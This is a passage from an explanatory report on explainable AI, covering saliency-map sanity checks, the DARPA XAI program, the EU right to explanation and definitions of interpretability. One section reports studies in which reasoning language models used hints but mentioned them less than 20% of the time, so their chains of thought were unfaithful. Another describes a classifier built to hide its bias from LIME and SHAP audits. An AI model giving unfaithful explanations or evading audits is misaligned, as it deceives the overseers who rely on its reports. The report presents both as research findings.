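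When the network's numbers became random, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. With integrated gradients, the bird's shape was still visible, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, no longer matched those in the original map. Adebayo and his colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without having learned anything.

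Later papers questioned how much these tests prove. Many photographs contain one main object, so maps from a trained network and a random one may both outline it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted that object and passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that uninformative maps can score well. It also reports that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the activity below them intact, so even a good map may change only partly. The tests are still useful as a warning against judging maps by eye, but they are a poor way to rank methods.

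### Hiding bias from LIME and SHAP

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest company could pass an audit that relied on explanations. LIME and SHAP learn about a model from altered copies of real cases, and many of these copies don't resemble real people. The researchers trained a detector to recognize the copies, and their program used a biased classifier for cases that looked real and a harmless one for cases that looked altered.

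The biased classifiers used only race or gender. The table shows the share of test cases in which the explanation ranked a harmless feature, rather than race or gender, as the most important.

| Data | Hidden feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants in Florida | race | 100% | 84% |
| US communities | racial makeup | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | gender | 91% | 85% |

The attack on LIME did not change any of the biased decisions on real cases. In the attack on SHAP, the disguised program matched the biased classifier on only 75% to 91% of real cases. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) proposes generating copies that resemble the training data, which makes them harder for the disguised program to detect. For bias this extreme, an auditor could also skip the explanations and compare the program's decisions for each group.

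### When methods disagree

Explanation methods can conflict on the same case even when nobody intends to deceive. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such conflicts. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their 11 top-ranked words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was 0.001. When they asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts, 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favorite method, or no solution.

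*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. It recommends checking that two methods use the same output, features and baseline, and that sampling error is small, before treating a difference as a real conflict. For the patient with fever and cough, fever scored +1 with SHAP and −2.3 with a narrow version of LIME because SHAP divided the whole score among the features, while LIME described how the model behaves for cases close to this patient.

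The user still has to know what a score measures. A doctor might take SHAP's +1 to mean that the sickness score would fall if the fever went away, when it would actually rise from 2 to 5. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how the output responds when a feature changes. The theorem covers the worst case, but they also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model, many times if necessary. Users can check a counterfactual explanation the same way.

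Explanations can also disagree because the models themselves differ. If income and tax paid are almost interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on tax. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model will then change between runs. To stay the same, it must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general, computer-checked proof of this conflict, which is common in practice. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction for the same case, and in 76.8% of pairs their three most important features were not the same. An audit might therefore correctly find that sex mattered in one model's decision but not in the other's.

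### Explanations that language models write

A large language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences. It may write out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought, or give reasons afterward if asked. Both kinds of explanation are easy to read, but the model generates them the same way it generates any other text, so they may not describe the calculations that produced the answer.

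In one test, researchers put a hint in the question, such as a suggestion that a certain answer is right, and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. Other studies still found reasoning models more faithful than ordinary language models.

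Researchers can also cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not depend on that text. *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes from such work that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer, but that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well.

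*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a proxy task, in which other AI models tried to predict a language model's behavior with and without its explanations. Explanations from every model tested made the predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These findings are compatible with the results on hints, because an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria well enough to help with prediction and still leave out an improper influence, which is often what an auditor most wants to find.

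*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of explanations do not suit language models, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. *Position* (2026) suggests using consistency between explanations and behavior as a training goal as well as a test. Developers could change the factors described as decisive in a model's explanation, check whether its answers change as the explanation implies, and train the model to make the two match.

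Mechanistic interpretability studies the calculations inside a network instead of scoring its inputs or relying on what it writes. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to re-express the network's activity as a larger set of features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each of these features tends to correspond to one concept, such as sports. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that features alone do not explain how a network produces an answer. Researchers therefore also look for circuits, groups of components that work together across layers, and test a proposed circuit by changing its parts and measuring the effect on the output. This can give stronger evidence of cause than a heat map, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites findings that several different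 circuits may account for the same behavior, so a circuit that passes this test may not be the only correct explanation.

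## What did DARPA's explainable AI program attempt and find?

The abbreviation XAI comes from *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), which used it for a feature of the Army training game Full Spectrum Command. The player commanded about 120 infantry soldiers. The computer broke each order, such as clearing a building, into smaller tasks for smaller units, and kept a log. After a mission, the player could replay it, click on a soldier and choose a question from a menu. A player who asked about the platoon's mission might learn that the platoon was clearing a building in two steps, first securing the perimeter and then assaulting.

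These were trace explanations, and like MYCIN's, they did not include the reasons behind the steps. The game could not explain why the soldiers had to secure the perimeter first, because its designers had given it only the order of the steps. To fix this, van Lent and colleagues suggested having a program derive the tactics from first principles, much as XPLAIN had derived its advice on digitalis. They had also removed the explanations of what squads and smaller units were doing, partly because these revealed behavior that departed from Army doctrine. An Army evaluation of the game reported nothing about the explanations.

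### The plan of 2016

Twelve years later, DARPA used the name for a much larger project. David Gunning, its manager, presented the plan to possible applicants on August 11, 2016. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), include a chart that compares learning methods by accuracy and explainability. In the chart, deep learning is the most accurate and the hardest to explain, while decision trees are the least accurate and the easiest to explain. DARPA wanted methods that were easier to explain but still performed well.

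The slides label the explainability scale "notional", so the chart illustrated a belief rather than measured results. Rudin objected to the chart in her 2018 article on high-stakes decisions, arguing that simple models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful features such as income or age.

DARPA planned three approaches. "Deep explanation" meant changing deep networks so that they learned features people could understand, or training a second network to generate explanations. In an example from a later program update, a network identifies a downy woodpecker and the explanation includes the red spot on its crown. "Interpretable models" meant learning models with a readable structure, such as rule lists or diagrams of causes. "Model induction" meant experimenting on a finished black-box model to infer a simpler model of it, as LIME does.

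The intended users were people who had to act on a system's output. In one of the program's two problem areas, software searches videos and other data and makes recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who has to decide which are false alarms. In the other, an operator sends drones or other autonomous systems on missions and has to decide which future tasks to give them. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because the program was interested in the psychology of explanation.

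### Who did the work, and what changed

The program ran from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams, each combining experts in machine learning with experts in how people use computers, built explainable systems. Gunning had expected each team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. A twelfth team, led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

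The evaluation plan called for comparing people who used a system with all of its explanations, with only some of them, and with none. It also called for a comparison with the best available system that could not produce explanations. This last comparison matters because a team might make its system less accurate in order to make it explainable. Users could then benefit from the explanations and still do worse than they would with the more accurate system.

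DARPA planned for each team to choose its own test problem at first. After 18 months, all the teams in a problem area would work on common problems set by the evaluator. The November 2017 program update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), still included this plan. By 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the problems, and in the end the teams worked on a variety of tasks. This let them choose tasks that suited their systems, but nobody could rank the three routes by comparing the teams' results.

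DARPA also dropped its plan for a computational model of explanation. The psychology team was supposed to write software that predicted how good an explanation was and how much it would help, and check the predictions against the other teams' experiments. Designers could then have tried out many explanations before recruiting anyone to test them. The program's managers called this goal "a bridge too far" in their 2021 retrospective, and the team delivered a theoretical model instead.

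The program added to its plan a system for scoring the design of the teams' user studies. These studies had about 12,700 participants, and researchers supervised about 1,900 of them.

### Oregon State's search for the best explanation

The Oregon State team, which included Margaret Burnett from the EluciDebug project, tested explanations of a program that played a simple strategy game. The program controlled a tank that had to attack something in one of four areas each turn. It had learned to play by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the points they earned. For every possible attack, it predicted the total points it would earn from then on, and it chose the attack with the highest prediction.

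A single total does not show what the program is trading off. The team therefore had it predict each type of reward separately and displayed the predictions as bars. Here is an invented example with three types of reward:

| Predicted points | Attack the fort | Attack the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemy forts | +130 | +60 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −50 | −10 |
| Damage to towns | −10 | −10 |
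| Total | 70 | 40 |

The program attacks the fort, and the bars show that it does so despite expecting more damage to its own side.

The other kind of explanation was a saliency map. To make it, the team changed one property of an object, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%, and measured how much the predictions changed. Objects that made a larger difference appeared brighter.

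In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people with no training in AI watched the program make 14 decisions. They saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. Each time, they predicted the program's choice before seeing it or any explanation. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the program made decisions, which the researchers scored.

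People who saw both explanations described the program significantly better than people who saw neither (*p* = 0.005). The reward bars also revealed a flaw in the program, which still predicted that it would lose points by attacking its own side. It had sometimes done so when making random moves during training, but it no longer made random moves. Only eight participants noticed the flaw, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

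The predictions did not follow the same pattern. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions in every group, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. On three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. In one of these, the program attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations guessed this, while one with both tried to weigh several factors and got it wrong. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

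The team summed up this result as "no clear winner". In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe what the team tried next. The earlier program predicted points but did not predict what would happen next in the game, which may be why people struggled to form a coherent picture of the program. The team built a new program, for a game based on StarCraft II, that predicted future states of the game and searched a tree of possible moves, which users could look through. In a study with 22 people, those who saw the tree made 48 comments that drew on the explanations, while those who saw a version without predictions of the future made 20. However, the group that saw the tree also had much more explanation to comment on.

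The team then noticed that people had to invent their own way of using the explanations, so it gave them a procedure adapted from the after-action review. The US Army had devised this kind of review in the 1970s, and Full Spectrum Command had also used it to structure explanations. Participants wrote down what they thought should happen next, watched the game, and described what had happened and why. They then looked at the explanation and suggested what the program should have done differently.

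In the final experiment, experienced players looked for ten known flaws in the program's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some had the review questions. Those who did reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the ten flaws, and more of their reports were correct, so they weren't just guessing more often. Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI system is a form of education, in which people need a way to work through the material. The experiment can't show how much the explanations themselves contributed, because no group answered the review questions without them.

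### An agent with nothing to explain

The team at Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, wanted to explain a program's moves by their causes. They began with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*). They had trained a program to play it well and hoped for explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would otherwise have gone straight on". Such a claim is easy to check by removing the enemy and running the program again.

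The results made no sense. After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was in the player rather than in their explanation software. They removed enemies, moved the player, or marked parts of the board as already visited, and the player's score collapsed each time. It had memorized good moves for situations it often met but had no general rule for choosing moves. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and wouldn't know what to do in a different scene.

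The team ran its main user study in StarCraft II. Participants defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group over to an AI helper. The researchers had designed the helper to fail in about a third of the attacks, under conditions such as an enemy in the bottom left of the map together with an odd number of marines. Participants played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper after studying explanations of its actions. The explanations improved their understanding and performance, and the team found no significant improvement without them. Some participants learned to lure enemies out of the area where the helper failed.

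This is evidence about decisions in a realistic task, which DARPA had asked for. But the conditions were favorable, because an experimenter guided people through the explanations and the planted failures, unlike the Amidar player's, followed exact rules that an explanation could reveal.

Even so, some people held on to their first impressions. A few saw the helper fail early and did not want to use it again. Others understood a correct explanation but still rejected it because no human would fail that way. The explanation was faithful, but they did not find it plausible. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler and more consistent AI might make a better teammate than a more capable one.

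### The psychology team

Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists the core of the psychology team as Clancey, Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller. Almost forty years earlier, Clancey had found that MYCIN's rules lacked justifications. The team reviewed work on explanation in philosophy and psychology, as well as older research on expert systems and tutoring programs. Developers of those systems had already learned that users misunderstand explanations, need to ask follow-up questions, and want to test a system for themselves.

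The team also gave the program a framework for what to measure. An explanation should improve the user's mental model, or understanding of how the system works. A better mental model should then improve performance and help the user judge when to trust the system. Researchers can test each step separately.

Understanding is the hardest of these to measure. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman, notes that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so asking them is not enough. Researchers can compare diagrams that users draw of how the system works with an expert's diagram, but they also need methods that are quick and easy to score.

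By 2023 the team had come to criticize the program's assumption that a system improves users' understanding by giving them an explanation. The team called this "spoon feeding" and argued that users build their own explanations by exploring a system, especially where it fails. The team also doubted that trust settles at a correct level, since one strange mistake by the system can destroy it. Oregon State's results support the emphasis on active users, because the review questions helped people who already had the explanations.

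### The managers' verdict

Gunning and Matt Turek, who both managed the program, published their retrospective in 2021 with Eric Vorm and Jennifer Wang. They reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that only gave decisions, and that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. The preference is weak evidence of success, since users of expert systems and recommenders had also liked explanations that did little to improve their choices. The claim about wrong answers is more important, because people most need help when the AI is wrong.

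The managers also conceded that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Different users needed different explanations, and no method worked for everyone. These findings were more modest than the promise in the 2016 slides that users of an explainable system would know when it would succeed, when it would fail and when to trust it.

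The retrospective does not combine the results of the teams' experiments, so readers cannot tell from it in how many experiments explanations improved decisions, how large the improvements were, or whether any of the three routes worked better than the others.

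## Does European law give people a right to an explanation?

DARPA wanted explanations for people who operate AI systems, but a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software doesn't operate the software and may never see it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and which has applied since May 2018, gives such applicants some rights against the bank. Lawyers disagreed about whether these included a right to an explanation until February 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they did, for decisions based solely on automated processing.

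### The texts in dispute

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Several other passages concern what a company making such a decision has to tell the person.

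| Text | What it requires | Does it mention explaining a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22(3) | A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person bring in a human, give their view and contest the decision | No |
| Articles 13 and 14 | A company that obtains personal data must tell people about such automated decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" | No |
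| Article 15 | The company must give the same information to anyone who asks what it holds on them | No |
| Recital 71 | The safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" | Yes |

A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble to an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duties on its own. The only passage that plainly mentions explaining a decision is a recital, so it is not binding.

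### Four views of the law

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to an explanation. They relied mainly on its requirement for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In their view, a company could meet this requirement only if a person could understand its trained model. An adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that people could find out which features mattered most or whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely. The GDPR allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever was greater, and also covered companies outside Europe that handled EU residents' data.

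Goodman and Flaxman also thought that explanations were necessary to enforce the GDPR's rules against discrimination. Removing race from a model's data achieves little if the model can infer race from an address, but removing everything that correlates with race may leave a useless model. A model can also discriminate without inferring race from other data. They simulated a bank that lends only if it can be confident that an applicant's chance of repaying is above 90%. White and non-white applicants all had a 95% chance, but when non-white people made up less than 30% of a sample of 500, the bank had too few records to be confident about them and refused them all.

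In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Their best evidence was the law's drafting history. The European Parliament's 2014 version listed an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final version mentions it only in the recital, which suggests that lawmakers considered a binding right and rejected it. They also pointed out that a company has to give the information in Articles 13 and 14 before it makes any decision, so that information can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so on their reading people are entitled to a global explanation but not a local one.

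Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that information is "meaningful" only if it is useful to the person who receives it, and that a person contesting a decision needs to know something about the reasons for it. They also questioned the distinction between describing a system and explaining a decision. A loan applicant who knows how a bank's model weighs income against debt can work out from their own figures why the bank refused them. This argument is convincing for a small model, but a readable description of a large neural network would leave out so much that it might not explain a particular refusal.

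Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right existed. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) calls the articles and recital a "strange mishmash" that countries might interpret differently. But they were more concerned with whether the right would help anyone, and their argument here was stronger. An applicant refused by a bank would have to suspect a problem, request an explanation, understand it and then challenge the bank alone. Even an accurate explanation of one refusal cannot show that the bank refuses too many people from one neighborhood. Edwards and Veale put more hope in parts of the GDPR that require organizations to assess risky systems before using them.

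### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt still thought companies should explain their decisions, even if the law did not require it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result in the future.

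To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered version of the applicant, *x′*, that minimizes

λ × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f* is the model and *y′* is the output the applicant wanted. The first part is small when the altered applicant gets nearly that output, and the second is small when the altered applicant resembles the real one. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to *y′*. To measure distance, it divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance from the middle value) and adds up the results. The division scales each change by how much people typically differ in that feature.

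Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for each $1,000 of income and two for each $1,000 of savings, subtracts two for each $1,000 they want to borrow, and approves anyone with at least 16 points. An applicant with an income of $36,000 and savings of $5,000 asks for $20,000. The score is 36 + 10 − 40 = 6, so the bank refuses. Any of these changes would add the missing ten points:

| Change | Typical spread of that feature | Distance |
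|---|---|---|
| Income rises by $10,000, to $46,000 | $20,000 | 0.5 |
| Savings rise by $5,000, to $10,000 | $5,000 | 1.0 |
| Loan falls by $5,000, to $15,000 | $4,000 | 1.25 |

With λ = 0.01, the search returns an income of $43,500, which scores 13.5 points, still too few for approval. With λ = 1, it returns $45,975, and the result approaches $46,000 as λ grows. The bank can then tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $46,000.

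The search only has to run the model on altered inputs, although gradients make it faster for a neural network. The applicant doesn't need to understand the model, and the bank doesn't have to reveal its formula. This is what Wachter and colleagues meant by not opening the black box. Unlike a feature attribution, the counterfactual also describes a change that would reverse the decision.

### Objections to counterfactuals

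The bank in the example could truthfully give any of the three answers, or a mixture such as $4,000 more income and a loan $3,000 smaller. The search picks the closest, but closeness depends on how someone chose to measure distance. Here it picks the extra $10,000 of income, which could take the applicant years, over the smaller loan, which they could request that afternoon, because the formula measures how unusual a change is among applicants in general, not how hard it would be for this one. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several different counterfactuals. This helps, but the bank still decides which ones to include.

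Some changes are impossible, such as becoming ten years younger. A bank can keep age fixed when it searches for counterfactuals. This makes the advice easier to act on for an applicant who wants the loan next year, but it hides any effect of age on the decision. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know whether a different age would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues noted that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but that failing to find one does not prove that race had no effect.

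Even a change the applicant can make may not have the predicted effect. The applicant might have to change employers to earn $46,000, which would lower the score if the model also considered time in the current job. Or the bank might retrain its model before the applicant returns. The counterfactual also does not justify treating people who earn $46,000 as safe borrowers and people who earn $45,000 as unsafe, which an applicant might well want to dispute.

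### How the law became a reason for research

Goodman and Flaxman had urged computer scientists to take the lead in designing explainable algorithms. Many papers presented the law as a motive. The paper on counterfactuals has the GDPR in its title, and the Alan Turing Institute supported its authors under a grant from EPSRC, a British public research funder. Public money therefore reached research on this question, but EPSRC may not have awarded the grant because of the GDPR.

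*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) sorts EU legal provisions by who should receive an explanation and for what purpose. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) offers a "playbook" for complying with transparency rules. It describes the right to explanation as written into the GDPR and quotes the recital, but adds that legal scholars disagree about what the text requires. The recital could therefore motivate technical research even though it has no binding force of its own and lawyers were still arguing about it.

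Research also grew for reasons other than the law. DARPA presented its plans, which were intended for different users, only two months after Goodman and Flaxman's paper appeared. The GDPR had a clearer influence on European policy. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) identifies the debate over the presumed right as the EU's first major discussion of explanations for algorithmic decisions. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) traces policy from there to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, and notes that another EU regulation requires online platforms to explain publicly how they rank results.

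### What the Court of Justice decided

The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in two cases about credit scores. In the first, a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

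In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that defense for cases where the lender draws strongly on the score. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. The CJEU held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, applicants could not get an explanation, because the agency would not have made a decision to explain and the lender generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which a company can break even if nobody complains. As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains, the German court still had to establish whether the score had been decisive for OQ and whether an exception applied.

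The ruling makes how much people rely on software a legal question. A bank cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off on decisions that always follow the score. But the score may fall outside the article if the bank's loan officers actually weigh it against other evidence and often depart from it.

In the second case, an Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic involved, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated under the same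 rule so that she could check her own score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process worked and what it decided. The court compared translations of the GDPR, in which the word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and "relevant" in Romanian, and treated these senses as complementary. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people need to understand a decision before they can contest it. It also used Recital 71, which is not itself binding, to interpret Article 15.

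The CJEU also ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete trace explanation could therefore be insufficient. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", which rules out a plausible but unfaithful explanation. It must also let the person understand which of their data it used. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining.

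The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how much CK's result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not require one or name a method. A single counterfactual might not be enough, because if Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that a higher income would have changed the result, she would not learn that the company had also used her address.

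Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. The CJEU held that an Austrian law conflicted with the GDPR because it denied access, as a rule, whenever access would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to keep information secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

### Decisions that people make with AI

Article 15 gives little help to loan applicants when the loan officer used an AI system but made the decision independently. Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers some of these cases.

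| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | Software alone, including a score that a lender draws strongly on | An organization, on the basis of an AI system's output |
| Systems covered | Any that use personal data to make such decisions | Most of those on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and hiring |
| Who has to explain | The organization responsible for processing the data | The organization that uses the AI system |
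| What it has to explain | The procedure and principles it actually applied | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An explanation of the AI system's "role" could be much less detailed than an explanation of how its model reached an output, and courts have not yet settled how much detail Article 86 requires.

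### Changes to both laws

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying both laws. The changes to the AI Act were adopted in June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes them as keeping the law's main provisions, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the final approval by the Council, which represents the member states. Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission had also proposed postponing the rules for those systems, so a delay could limit the article's use in practice.

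The GDPR changes have met more resistance. The Commission wanted Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a draft from April, restores the prohibition. But it makes the contract exception easier to use, since an automated decision could count as "necessary" even if a human could have made it. A bank could automate more of its lending decisions, although it would still have to explain them under Article 15.

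The Commission also proposed letting companies refuse requests under Article 15 from people who used the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. That might have included an applicant who mainly wanted to overturn a rejection. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, instead requires the company to show an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, gives Uber drivers as an example of people such limits could affect, because they have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

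The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks between the institutions could begin only once Parliament had agreed its own position. In mid-November the GDPR changes were still planned, so the articles that the CJEU had interpreted remained in force.

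## What do "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" mean?

Computer scientists used "interpretable" in conflicting ways, and they had no authority to settle its meaning, as a court could settle what the GDPR meant by "meaningful information". Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, quote two definitions. Biran and Cotton wrote in 2017 that a system is interpretable if people can understand its operations, either directly or through "a produced explanation". Gilpin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the goal of interpretability is to describe a system's internals in a way that people understand. If a bank added a good explanation tool to its black-box system, the system might meet the first definition, but it would fail the second if the tool looked only at inputs and outputs, as LIME does.

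### What Lipton separated

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. He described transparency as understanding how a model works and divided it into three kinds. He distinguished it from post-hoc explanation, which can be useful even if it leaves the model's workings obscure.

He mainly argued against the belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A loan officer can do this on paper with six features, but checking one application with 5,000 features would take almost seven hours at five seconds per feature.

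| Property | What it requires | Does a linear model with 5,000 features have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time | No |
| Decomposability | Every input, weight and step has a meaning that people can grasp | Only if the features are meaningful, and the weights can still mislead |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand how the training method behaves | Yes, because they can prove that training reaches a single solution |
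| Post-hoc explanation | People can learn something useful from the finished model | Yes, though a deep network sometimes offers more |

Lipton's example of a misleading weight is vaccination in a model of flu risk. The weight can be positive or negative, depending on which other features the model includes. These invented figures show how:

| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
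|---|---|---|
| Older people | 90 of 900 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Younger people | 2 of 100 (2%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| Everyone | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

The vaccine halves the risk in both age groups. But a model that leaves out age will give vaccination a positive weight, as if it caused flu, because older people get more vaccinations and more flu.

*The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015) had already questioned whether large linear models were easier to interpret than neural networks. Lipton answered that it depends on which property is meant. To match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features that may mean little to a reader, while the deep network can start from plain words or pixels. A small neural network may also be easier to work through than a huge rule list.

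Lipton pointed out that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. They explain their decisions after the fact, and not always honestly. College admissions officers, for instance, have hidden discrimination by saying they chose applicants for "leadership". He warned that developers who train software to give satisfying reasons might reproduce this behavior.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

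Rudin treats "interpretable" and "explainable" as rival approaches. An interpretable model has a form that people in the field can use or that fits what they know about the subject. "Explainable" machine learning keeps a black-box model and adds a second model to explain it. She argues that this second model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, people could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, users don't know which explanations belong to the other 10%.

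This is a strong objection to any simple model that stands in for a whole black box, but it does not apply to every post-hoc explanation. A bank can truthfully tell an applicant that its black box would have approved the application with an income of $46,000. That explanation is incomplete, and Rudin objects to incomplete explanations too. In one of her examples, the saliency map for labeling a photograph a husky looks almost the same as the map for labeling it a flute.

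A second model may reproduce every decision of the first, but for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race could approximate COMPAS even if COMPAS did not use race.

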